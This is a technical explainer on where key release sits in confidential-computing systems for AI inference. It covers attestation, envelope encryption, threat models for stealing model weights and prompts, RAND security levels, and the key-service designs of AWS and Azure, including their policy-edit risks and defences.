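# Where to place key release in confidential computing systems for AI inference

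## How an AI server gets the key to encrypted weights and prompts

Confidential computing runs software on a machine while keeping the machine's operator from reading the data inside it. Disk encryption protects stored data and network encryption protects data in transit, but a processor needs unencrypted values to compute with, and on an ordinary server anyone with administrator rights can copy those values out of memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts and isolates a workload's memory. It also signs a record of the software it loaded, which someone elsewhere can check before sending anything secret.

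AI inference means running a trained model on users' requests. The secrets are the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the users' prompts. Both reach the server encrypted, and some component must then decide whether that server may have the decryption keys. Operators have put this component in a cloud provider's key service, in a broker that the model's owner runs, inside a second protected machine, or spread it over several companies. Some designs have no such component, and the inference server makes its own keys. Most of the designs share the same basic exchange and differ mainly in who runs each part.

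### Three parties and an attacker

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and the architecture. The data owner, who may be a single user or a hospital with patient records, wants to hide the prompts and the answers. The service provider owns the computers and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets. The provider also worries that customers' code may be malicious and may try to break out into the rest of the cluster, a risk that NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* includes in its "Trust Dilemma".

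Homomorphic encryption would in principle let a server compute on the weights and prompt without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for inference at the scale and speed that AI services need. The weights and prompt therefore have to be present unencrypted in the same place, and the design has to control where that is.

The threat model from Pattern Labs and Anthropic assumes an attacker with complete control of the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and each of the three parties treats the other two as possible attackers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) adds that on servers with GPUs, the attacker can watch and alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, or detach it and assign it to another virtual machine.

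This model doesn't cover availability, which confidential computing can't guarantee because whoever controls the host can always switch it off. Gu and colleagues also exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring inside. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists more exclusions, including side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces), bugs in the inference code, and applications that log the prompts they receive.

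### What the hardware proves

The protected area is a trusted execution environment, or TEE. In current AI servers it is usually a whole virtual machine, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP shields from the host's operating system and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. As the TEE starts, the platform computes a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of each piece of software it loads, from the firmware and bootloader to the operating system and application. Changing one byte of the software changes its measurement.

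Attestation is the hardware's signed statement of those measurements. The signing key traces back to a secret in the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it with a certificate. A remote party who trusts the manufacturer can therefore learn which software started inside the TEE without trusting the host that delivers the message. Attestation doesn't show whether that software is any good. An approved image with a security hole still produces a valid attestation, and so does an image written to copy prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source code. They also want a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical program and so the same measurement.

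The image is normally not secret, and the provider's machine has to load it, so anyone could extract a key that the model owner had placed inside. Key release exists because the TEE therefore starts with none of the model owner's secrets and has to request them.

The GPU needs its own attestation, in addition to the main processor's. A disk or network card can carry encrypted data without reading it, but a GPU computes on the data, and Gu and colleagues point out that code and data must therefore be unencrypted in GPU memory. The PCIe link between the processor and the GPU is also open to the attacker. NVIDIA encrypts the session between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, and uses a firewall to keep the host out of the protected region of GPU memory. Attestation is still necessary because an encrypted session with a counterfeit or tampered GPU would protect nothing.

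Gu and colleagues traced this process on NVIDIA's H100. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique identity key in its fuses. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the attestation report. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks an online NVIDIA service for revoked certificates. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct measurements and compares them with the 64 records in the report. The certificates, revocation data and firmware records that a verifier needs for such checks are called attestation collateral.

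The protection that a passing GPU attestation guarantees depends on the chip's generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its on-package memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so when a model is spread over several H100s, protected traffic between them has to go through the host. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt NVLink, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the remote party checks an Intel TDX attestation and the NVIDIA report together. A model owner who cares about the difference has to list the permitted GPU models in the key-release rule.

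### Two layers of keys

A large model's weights run to hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody wants to push them through a key service. Designers use envelope encryption instead. The model owner generates a data key *D* and encrypts the weights *W* with it, then encrypts *D* itself under a second, wrapping key *K*:

*C* = Enc(*D*, *W*)  and  *E* = Enc(*K*, *D*)

The encrypted weights *C* and the wrapped key *E* can both sit in ordinary cloud storage. *K* stays inside a key management service (KMS), which holds keys and performs operations with them under a policy. To decrypt the weights, a server sends the short value *E* to the KMS, which unwraps it and returns the weight key *D*.

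Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that, with this arrangement, reading the model requires authorisation under the KMS's policy rather than knowledge of a key. A thief who steals everything in the storage bucket gets *C* and *E* but can't read either. The theft still matters a little, because the thief can keep the files in case someone later breaks into the KMS or breaks the cipher.

### One release, step by step

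*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives a worked example for an encrypted model, with a prototype on an Intel TDX virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud. *KBS Attestation Protocol*, the specification behind the open-source key broker Trustee, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe similar exchanges. The details vary, but a full version runs as follows, starting from a TEE that has booted and can access the encrypted weights.

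1. The server contacts the key broker, the front end for key requests, and receives a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use. The server must include the nonce in its attestation. Otherwise an attacker could record the attestation of a healthy server and replay it later. A nonce also spares the TEE from needing a clock, which matters because many TEEs have to take the time from the untrusted host.

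2. The server generates a temporary key pair inside the TEE, keeps the private half there, and asks the hardware to sign its measurements together with a hash of the nonce and the public half. This defeats substitution. All the server's traffic passes through the host, which could otherwise forward a genuine attestation, attach a public key of its own and collect the reply. An ordinary HTTPS connection does not solve this, because it assures the server that it has reached the real broker and gives the broker no assurance about what sits at the server's end.

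3. The verifier checks the evidence. It follows the signatures to the manufacturers' root certificates, looks for revocations, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurements of processor, software image and GPU with its reference values, the list of approved measurements. This step stops imitation hardware, outdated firmware and altered software. NVIDIA's verifier also rejects a machine with security features turned off.

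4. The broker applies the release policy, the rule stating which attested workloads may have which key. A server can be genuine, up to date and running approved software and still have no business with this particular model. A broker that withholds the key whenever a check fails or cannot finish is said to fail closed.

5. The broker encrypts the weight key to the temporary public key from step 2 and sends it. The host, the load balancer and anyone on the network can copy the message, but only the TEE that made the key pair can open it.

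6. The server recovers the weight key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link. From here on the broker has no hold over that copy of the key. It can refuse the next request, but a refusal does not reach into a server that is already running.

Steps 3 and 4 can follow either of two models that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to the broker. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the broker, which forwards it to the verifier. Bartock and colleagues use the passport model. The server can reuse the signed result, which saves time when it needs several secrets, but the broker then relies on a check that may be minutes or hours old. Birkholz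 and colleagues note that no method removes this problem entirely, because a machine's state can change immediately after the hardware signs the evidence.

### Prompt keys

Weights are sent from one owner to a few servers and stay there, while prompts arrive continually from many users, and protecting them serves those users rather than the model owner. In the simplest arrangement, the service provider decrypts each prompt on arrival and passes it to the TEE. This hides the prompt from the model owner, but the provider can still read it. End-to-end encryption prevents the provider from reading prompts because only the TEE can decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to implement it.

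In one, the TEE makes the prompt key itself. The user's software fetches an attestation containing the matching public key, checks it, and encrypts the prompt to that key. The AI company Cohere has a product that works this way. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the private key originates in the TEE, Cohere never receives it, and the client refuses to connect if the environment is not genuine or is running unexpected code. The user's device, with help from an outside verifier, decides whether to trust the TEE with the prompt, as a broker does with weights, so no service releases a key.

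In the other design, a KMS holds the prompt key and lets only an attested TEE use it to decrypt prompts, much as in the six steps above. Any approved server in a large fleet can then open any request, but the drawback is that the KMS can release the key.

One system can have separate key-release rules for the model owner and the data owner. The model owner wants the key to the weights released only to software that does not leak them, while the data owner wants the key to the prompts released only to software that neither stores nor forwards them. The same software image may satisfy the model owner's rules but fail the data owner's, especially if the model owner built it alone.

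### The parts of key-release logic

"The key service" refers to several components that can belong to different organisations. The table compares the prototype by Bartock and colleagues with Trustee. NVIDIA's *Attestation* explains Trustee's components.

| Component | Job | Prototype by Bartock and colleagues | Trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Checks signatures, freshness and measurements | Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online service | Attestation Service |
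| Reference values | List the approved measurements | Entries in the broker's policy | Reference Value Provider Service |
| Release policy | States which workload may have which key | One policy in the broker and an independent one in the KMS | Rules that deny by default any request without valid evidence |
| Key broker | Receives the request and returns the key | Intel Key Broker Service | Key Broker Service |
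| Key store | Holds the keys | Separate KMS | Secrets registered with the broker |

Under the prototype's second policy, the key is released only if both the broker and the KMS approve the release. If one administrator controls both, the extra check adds little protection.

Key-release logic also includes the rules on who may change these parts. Someone must be able to change them, because every software update produces new measurements and the old reference values would lock out the updated server. However, whoever can approve an update can also approve a different program. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires a defined process for registering measurements and asks operators to record the policy version with each key release or denial.

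The system's designer chooses who controls key release. In NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model provider manages the verifier, the reference values and the key-release service, or contracts someone else to do so. Chip makers retain some control whoever is chosen, because the verifier depends on their certificates and revocation data. According to NVIDIA's threat model, the design does not protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator.

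## Why the key service decides whether the other protections hold

The reference design that Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published in June 2025 relies on a KMS to unwrap the weight key for attested servers. According to Anthropic's accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the decision about which environments to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver".

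1. An attacker may steal the encrypted weights.
2. Encryption then protects the weights only while the attacker lacks the key.
3. The key service decides who gets the key.
4. Anyone who can make the key service decide wrongly can therefore read the weights, however well the inference servers protect their memory.

Step 1 is an assumption of the threat model, but also partly a choice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic let operators store encrypted weights less securely than the TEE, which is convenient but makes the key more important. The largest models have up to a few trillion parameters, or a few terabytes at one byte each. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes, so a thief who has already copied the encrypted files needs to steal only 32 more bytes. An operator can make step 1 harder by keeping the encrypted files behind a deliberately slow connection, though few people would do this with an ordinary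 storage bucket.

Step 3 needs a qualification, because the key service can't control servers that already have the key. An attacker who breaks into one of them can bypass the key service. So the argument shows that a weak key service is enough to lose the weights, but not that a strong one is enough to protect them.

The same reasoning applies to prompts when a KMS holds the prompt key. The host relays every encrypted prompt and can record them all, so whoever later obtains the key can read the whole archive.

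### Four ways to obtain a key

The most direct way for an attacker to get the weight key is to boot the approved image on a suitable machine, pass attestation and receive the key. Memory isolation normally makes this pointless, because the attacker still can't read the key. That protection fails if the image has an exploitable bug, which is why owners have to withdraw approval from retired versions. It also fails if the release policy accepts a TEE in debug mode, where the host can inspect what the program is doing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if a debug-mode TEE can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside a TEE as well.

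An attacker can instead change the release policy or the reference values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone with permission to edit the KMS policy can in practice decrypt the weights. An attacker could gain that access by phishing an editor, stealing their access token or recruiting them.

Reference values are easier to overlook than the policy. Adding the measurement of a program that copies out the weights to the list of reference values has the same effect as editing the policy, and the people who maintain the list may not work for the model owner. In NVIDIA's release flow, the model provider defines the policy, but the confidential-computing software provider and the platform operator register the reference values. Under NVIDIA's threat model, the platform operator should have no access to model keys, and neither should the software provider unless it explicitly runs a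 trusted key-release service. Either could still get a key indirectly by registering the wrong measurement, unless the model provider checks each entry against its own build.

Anyone who reads the key store bypasses the policy. A good KMS never exports its stored keys, which protects them well against customers who call the service but much less against whoever runs the underlying machines.

The remaining way is to forge the evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give several routes: a KMS that checks attestation signatures incorrectly, a hash function for which an attacker can find two inputs with the same output, or a stolen attestation signing key. Physical access may provide another. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), TEE designs have tended to give up resistance to physical attack for low overhead, so a remote party has to assess a machine's location separately from its attestation.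 Someone who extracts the signing key from a single genuine chip could use it to sign false attestations for an unprotected machine.

Memory isolation on the inference servers doesn't by itself stop an attacker from changing the key-release policy, stealing keys from the key store or forging attestation evidence. Any of these can put the key on a machine the attacker chooses, so they never have to touch a protected server. Running the key store in a TEE would make its contents harder to read, but it wouldn't determine who may change the policy or help the verifier recognise forged evidence.

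Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights and, for especially risky models, keeping the KMS offline by default. Logs can reveal an illicit request to the KMS, but they are less useful against someone who has copied the key itself, because that person can decrypt stolen weights without contacting the KMS.

### Where the KMS can run

The design considers three locations for the KMS that protects the weights.

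| Location | Stated advantage | Stated costs |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS, in the model owner's account | Most convenient, and may support attestation rules natively | An attacker who compromises the account or the provider can decrypt the weights |
| A custom KMS on a machine belonging to the model owner | Removes the risk that an attacker edits the cloud policy | Traffic crosses an outside network, and the owner must build both a secure KMS and a correct attestation check |
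| A custom KMS inside the inference TEE | The key never leaves the TEE, and the KMS needs no outside connection | The KMS is still hard to build, and some TEEs offer nowhere lasting to keep the key |

Under the heading "Assurance-breaking KMS placement", Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a provider that runs the KMS can reach it both over the network and physically in the data centre, and could bypass its policies. They extend the warning to any KMS that someone other than the model owner controls, if only software policies protect it. This broader warning does not cover a KMS that an outside company operates if hardware also protects it.

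The warning is about weights and has to be reversed for prompts, because a KMS on the model owner's machine does not keep a user's prompts from the model owner. A location that is right for the weight key may therefore be wrong for the prompt key.

An owner-run KMS seems to reduce the risk of policy edits rather than eliminate it. It still needs a release policy, and its administrators can still change that policy or lose their passwords. It does remove the route through the cloud account, but the owner then has to write or operate the attestation check, where one mistake can let forged evidence through.

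Putting the KMS inside the inference TEE removes the separate service, but can make it hard to recover the key after a restart. Some virtual-machine TEEs have neither persistent storage nor a way to regenerate the same secret random numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a TEE that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory, though they acknowledge that this complicates the engineering. Someone must still approve the image that contains the KMS.

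Anthropic says it is exploring another arrangement, in which other parties validate the trusted code and manage independent key servers. It describes the whole project as early research and doesn't commit to a location for key release.

### What RAND asks for at its top security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant for models with dangerous capabilities, which state-backed groups and the most capable nation-states may try to steal. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for judging how much security a set of measures provides, not as a compliance standard.

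At SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing "when available", on three conditions:

- The TEE has protection against physical attacks. RAND noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not have it at the time.
- A key generated within the TEE encrypts the weights, and only the TEE stores that key.
- The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code. The code may output the model's responses, but not the weights, the key or anything else.

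Under SL5, everything in SL4 still applies, and the weights stay either on a completely isolated network or in specialised hardware modules. With the modules, the weights themselves, not just their keys, would exist only within the TEE, and the hardware would limit what anyone could do with them. RAND knew of no working example of such a module.

SL5 also forbids any means of recovering a lost key, so losing the key means losing the data. Security rules still apply during an outage, so engineers may not break them to restore service.

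Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require a KMS inside the inference TEE. They reason that only the TEE should store the key, and a KMS at the cloud provider or on the owner's machine keeps a copy elsewhere. Their reading carries some weight because Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, as Irregular notes.

Still, RAND's phrase "only within the TEE" fits a single server better than a fleet. If every inference server makes its own key, someone has to encrypt a separate copy of the weights for each server. If the servers share a key, one TEE has to check the others' attestations and then pass them the key, which is key release again. A KMS in its own TEE, separate from the inference servers, arguably meets RAND's aim of keeping the key out of human hands, but it fits the wording only loosely.

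RAND's later publications don't settle this. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to research know-how and say their new levels build on the levels for weights rather than replace them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a security guide, explains TEEs and lists commercial products but sets no rule on where the key should be.

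The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists, gives more specific guidance in its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft puts key storage on the AI accelerator, in a dedicated secure element that the host can't access. Data arrives encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts it. This is stricter than keeping the key in the memory of a confidential virtual machine, because the main processor isn't involved in decryption.

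As of March 2026, chips still fell short of RAND's first condition for SL4. Thiergart and colleagues observe that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell depends on a TEE on the main processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked confidential computing fourth among security priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The agenda lists the complexity of managing keys at scale as one possible reason organisations have not deployed confidential AI.

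### When the approved code leaks

Even if the key service releases the weight key only to approved software on genuine hardware, an attacker can still steal the weights by exploiting a bug in that software. Suppose an inference server passes attestation and receives the key, but its code for reading prompts has a bug. An attacker could send a request that exploits the bug, run their own program inside the TEE and copy out the weights.

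This objection is sound. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list possible flaws in the prompt parser, the Linux kernel, libraries such as PyTorch, and the network clients inside the TEE, which must communicate through a host that the attacker may control. An attacker can also compromise the build environment and insert malicious code before anyone measures the image. The normal approval process would then add the compromised image's measurement to the reference values. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much other software.

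One response is to give the key to less code. Anthropic describes a small trusted loader that decrypts data, sends it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often without putting the secrets at risk. The loader accepts only accelerator programs that a secure build server has signed, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

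Having the key service check only the loader makes the trusted code easier to audit, but it also gives the build server that signs the loader's programs some of the power to approve code. Those programs can change without changing the loader's measurement, so anyone who can make the build server sign a program can run it near the decrypted weights without editing the release policy. The signing process is therefore as sensitive as the reference values in controlling who can reach the weights.

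Signatures on individual programs may not be enough either. Thiergart and colleagues describe composition attacks, in which a compromised host runs approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks data. They suggest firmware that enforces an approved sequence, or larger combined programs checked for leaks both individually and together. They leave open whether either approach is practical for ordinary training and inference.

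A cap on outgoing bandwidth can limit the damage when all of these protections fail. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that restricts total output per year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 percent. Thiergart and colleagues also use a physical cap, and note that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The cap does little to protect users' prompts. A prompt is often no longer than its answer, so a faulty server could leak it without exceeding any sensible limit.

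The inference code therefore matters as much as the key for protecting prompts. A bug in that code exposes whatever the affected servers process, while a stolen prompt key exposes everything encrypted to it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) calls confidential computing a "useful, but partial" defence, a description that also fits key release. Wherever an attacker can get hold of the encrypted files or traffic, keeping them secret requires both control over the key and approved software that handles the decrypted data safely.

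## Release by the cloud provider's key service: AWS and Azure

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure run key services that can check an attestation before releasing a key. A model owner who uses one writes a release policy instead of building a broker. But the company that owns the inference servers then also runs the key store and the software that applies the policy.

### How AWS KMS checks a server

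AWS has two kinds of attested environment. The first is a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine split off from an ordinary rented server. The second is a whole rented server, for which AWS (2025) added attestation through NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that records what the server booted. The second kind is easier to use with a GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that when the whole virtual machine is the TEE, an attached accelerator is already inside the boundary, but so is much more software that an attacker could exploit.

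AWS lists five KMS operations that accept an attestation document: Decrypt, DeriveSharedSecret, GenerateDataKey, GenerateDataKeyPair and GenerateRandom. Of these, Decrypt unwraps a weight key. Release follows the usual steps, except that KMS acts as verifier, broker and key store, and the server also needs ordinary AWS credentials. KMS encrypts the unwrapped weight key to the public key in the attestation document.

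The list does not include Encrypt, so an enclave that needs to encrypt data under attestation has to request a data key and do the encryption itself (Trail of Bits, *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, 2026).

Every KMS key has one key policy. Measurements sit in numbered registers (PCRs), and the policy can name the value that a register must hold. In words, the example in AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* amounts to this:

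> The role "data-processing" may decrypt with this key if the request carries a signed NitroTPM attestation document in which register 4 has the following value.

A request without an attestation document doesn't meet the condition, so this statement gives it no access, but another statement in the same policy might. Trail of Bits shows a policy whose second statement correctly ties decryption to one enclave image, while the first gives full access to the account's "root". Here "root" means the whole account rather than a single user, so any role in the account can decrypt without an enclave if the account's own permission system allows it. AWS creates a similarly open key policy when the owner supplies none. Prowler, a catalogue of cloud security checks, suggests adding an explicit rule that denies decryption whenever the attestation is missing.

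KMS also checks freshness less strictly than the nonce-based exchange described earlier. It accepts attestation documents up to five minutes old, ignores their nonce field and doesn't tie a document to a particular request. According to Trail of Bits, a malicious host can therefore copy a document and attach it to its own requests. The host can't read the replies, but it can confuse the enclave by passing them to it at the wrong time. Trail of Bits recommends an encrypted connection that starts inside the enclave and accepts only certificates from Amazon's certificate authority.

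### The policy-edit attack

None of these checks helps if an attacker can change the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example that begins with a stolen administrator account at a model owner that uses AWS:

1. The thief looks through the account's storage and finds the encrypted weights.
2. The thief finds the KMS key that protects them.
3. The thief edits the key policy to allow their own user to decrypt.
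4. KMS unwraps the weight key for the thief, who can then decrypt the weights on any computer.

Step 3 takes a single call, PutKeyPolicy, and AWS warns that anyone with permission to make it can replace the whole policy. A more careful thief could leave the attestation condition in place and add the measurement of an enclave they wrote. The logs would then record the decryption as an attested request, but they would also record the policy change.

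The obvious defence is to separate duties. The AWS console does this in part by default, letting a key's administrators manage the key but not decrypt with it. However, AWS's *Default key policy* warns that administrators can change the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt, so this kind of separation prevents accidents more than theft.

Keeping the key in a different AWS account from the weights and the inference servers works better. AWS doesn't let anyone change a key policy from another account, so the thief would need to steal a second administrator's access. This helps much less if the same few people administer both accounts from the same laptops.

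Requiring several people to approve a policy change would address the attack more directly. AWS describes multi-person approval for sensitive operations, but only for its own staff. A single authorised caller on the customer's side can change a key policy. The owner can add an approval step by giving permission to change the policy only to a deployment system that waits for two reviewers, but whoever administers that system may be able to skip the reviewers. Trail of Bits also suggest requiring multi-factor authentication for critical operations such as deleting a key. Requiring it for policy changes too would make a stolen password less useful.

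Alerts are inexpensive and worth having. detection.fyi's *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* describes one for policy changes and advises reserving the permission to make such changes for emergency roles, at least after an unauthorised change. But unwrapping a weight key takes one request, so a thief may have the key before anyone reads the alert, and restoring the old policy doesn't undo that. An alert is more useful if the thief still has terabytes of encrypted weights to download.

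### Freezing the policy on AWS

The owner can go further and deny PutKeyPolicy to everyone, including themselves. AWS treats this as a likely mistake and requires the caller to override a safety check. If the policy also requires the hash of one enclave image (PCR0), only that image can use the key.

Trail of Bits notes that updates and bug fixes then become difficult. Each new image needs a new KMS key with its own policy. This is tolerable for weights, because an owner who kept a copy of the weight key can wrap it again with the new KMS key. It is harder if the secret exists only inside the enclave, as a prompt key might, because the old image then has to transfer the secret to the new one. Developers have to build that transfer into the old image before they freeze its policy.

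The policy can instead name the certificate that signed the image (PCR8). New versions then work without a policy change, but whoever controls the signing key can approve code. Old versions also keep working, including any with a known vulnerability, which allows what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

AWS Support can replace even a frozen policy with the default one at the owner's request. *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024) describes how an administrator named Alice could abuse this to take over a key that only her colleague Bob may manage. She deletes Bob's user, changes the account's contact number to her own and tells AWS Support that nobody can manage the key. AWS confirms this, asks her to create a recovery user and phones the contact number to verify the request. Alice answers, and AWS gives her new user control of the key.

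Alice uses that control to delete the key, but she could instead have given herself permission to decrypt with it. The method works only with a paid support plan and a key that has no other remaining administrator. Wittig suggests an organisation-wide rule against changing the account's contact details. AWS may have tightened its checks since January 2024. However, Trail of Bits still described the support route as open in August 2026, and didn't know how AWS authenticates such requests.

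Insider access to the KMS key is a bigger problem for prompts than for weights. A user can check the enclave's attestation, but it doesn't show whether an insider at the model owner can use the key directly. Trail of Bits suggests building a hash of the expected key policy into the enclave, which checks the live policy against it before sending any request. Someone could still change the policy just after the check, so this works only if nobody can change the policy. Trail of Bits knows of no public log that shows outsiders changes to KMS key policies.

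### Azure exports the key

Azure's equivalent, secure key release, works with the Premium tier of Azure Key Vault and with Managed HSM. Both keep keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that perform cryptographic operations without revealing the key. Microsoft allows a Managed HSM key to be exported only if it has a release policy.

Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes the procedure. The owner creates an exportable key with a policy attached. Release follows the passport model, and Microsoft runs both the verifier and the key service. The verifier, Microsoft Azure Attestation, gives the TEE a signed token, which the key service checks against the policy. If the token satisfies the policy, the key service encrypts the key to a public key that the TEE holds and exports it.

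On AWS, the wrapping key stays in KMS and the server receives only the data keys it requests. On Azure, the TEE receives the released key itself. If that is a wrapping key and an attacker extracts it from a faulty server, the attacker can unwrap every data key under it, including any that the owner wraps later. Withdrawing approval of the server doesn't stop this, so the owner has to replace the wrapping key.

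The policy also has to check which software will receive the key. In Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing*, the first policy for AMD virtual machines requires genuine AMD hardware and a compliant Azure confidential machine, but doesn't check which inference software is running. Key Vault separately requires permission to release the key, but an attacker who steals that permission could boot their own compliant machine and run any software on it. A second example also requires the ID of a particular machine, but still doesn't measure the application. The container example comes much closer to what a model owner needs because it includes a hash of the configuration that specifies which containers may run.

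Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Key Vault works with verifiers other than Microsoft Azure Attestation. The guide to secure key release says it doesn't, but *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says that other attestation servers may work if their tokens have the right format and their certificates trace back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. An owner who wants an independent verifier should test whether Key Vault accepts it before designing a system around it.

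### Azure's immutable policies

Azure has a built-in setting for locking a key's release policy, which AWS customers have to improvise. Microsoft's *az keyvault key* states that release policies can be changed by default, but the owner can mark one as immutable. After that, according to Microsoft's *Create Key*, nobody can change the policy "under any circumstances".

An immutable release policy prevents a thief with a stolen administrator account from adding their own machine to the policy, but it governs only export of the key. Azure can also decrypt inside the vault, which is a separate operation with its own permission. If the key allows that operation and the thief can grant themselves the permission, the vault will unwrap the weight key without attestation. An immutable release policy therefore protects the weights only if the owner also blocks decryption inside the vault.

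Updating an image takes about as much work as on AWS. If the policy requires an exact measurement, a new image needs a new version of the key, and the owner must rewrap the weight key under that version. The old version keeps its old policy, so a retired image with a security hole can still obtain the old key until the owner disables that version. Azure's delete command can't remove a single version.

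An immutable policy can still allow program updates. Microsoft's examples for Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program, include conditions on who signed the program and on a minimum version number. Together, these would allow signed updates and block the oldest versions. But because the policy is immutable, the owner can't raise the minimum when someone finds a bug in a version it already allows.

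### Whether the provider can reach its own key service

The cloud provider is harder to defend against than an outsider or one of the model owner's employees. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the provider could bypass the policies of a KMS that it runs. *SoK* (2025), an academic analysis of confidential virtual machines on Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, found that all three providers keep control of components that attestation depends on, and that their marketing may give customers "a misleading sense of security".

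The providers first cite their hardware. AWS keeps KMS keys in HSMs certified to level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3 and says that even its own employees cannot retrieve the keys in plaintext. It also requires several employees to act together to administer the HSMs. An HSM protects well against copying of the wrapping key, but it still uses the key for any request that the surrounding system authorises.

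The weight key is also more exposed than the wrapping key, because KMS has to unwrap it and encrypt it again for the server. Trail of Bits think the re-encryption probably happens outside the HSM, which would make AWS insiders a theoretical threat. If they are right, the weight key is briefly in the memory of an ordinary AWS-run machine.

AWS responds to the insider threat by saying that KMS and the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented servers, give operators no technical means to reach customer data. An outside review by the security consultancy NCC Group supports part of this claim. Liguori quotes its finding in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*: "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps". NCC Group backed seven statements, including that no AWS employee can log in to a Nitro host or put their own code on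 it.

The review provides evidence on only part of the dispute. AWS commissioned it in late 2022, and Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes it as an architecture review. The seven statements concern Nitro hosts rather than KMS, and the review predates NitroTPM attestation for whole servers.

Microsoft relies more on attestation. It runs the critical parts of Azure Attestation inside an SGX enclave to keep itself "operationally out of" the trusted components. A customer can check that the key that signs the tokens belongs to a genuine enclave, but the value Microsoft provides for comparison identifies the signer of the enclave's code, which is Microsoft. During key release, Key Vault decides whether to accept the token, so a customer who finds a problem can't make Key Vault reject the token.

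These measures should make it hard for one rogue employee to obtain a key. They are less convincing against the provider as a company, or against a government that can compel it, because the provider writes and deploys the software that enforces the restrictions. Model owners have to decide whether that threat is realistic, though for many of them a stolen administrator account is probably more urgent.

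### Who signs the attestation

An owner who doesn't trust the provider's KMS can run one elsewhere. How much that achieves depends on who signs the evidence it receives.

| Arrangement | Signs the hardware evidence | Verifies it | Applies the release policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro with AWS KMS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Nitro with the owner's KMS | AWS | Model owner | Model owner |
| AMD machine on Azure with Key Vault | AMD | Microsoft | Microsoft |
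| AMD or Intel machine with the owner's KMS | AMD or Intel | Model owner | Model owner |

With Nitro Enclaves, the signed document comes from AWS's own hypervisor, as Anjuna's *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation* explains. If AWS signed a false document, the owner's KMS could not detect it and would release the key. AWS also provides the isolation, so a dishonest AWS could wait for a genuine enclave to receive the key and then read the enclave's memory. Using the owner's KMS instead of AWS KMS protects against a stolen cloud account and weaknesses in AWS KMS, but the owner still has to trust AWS.

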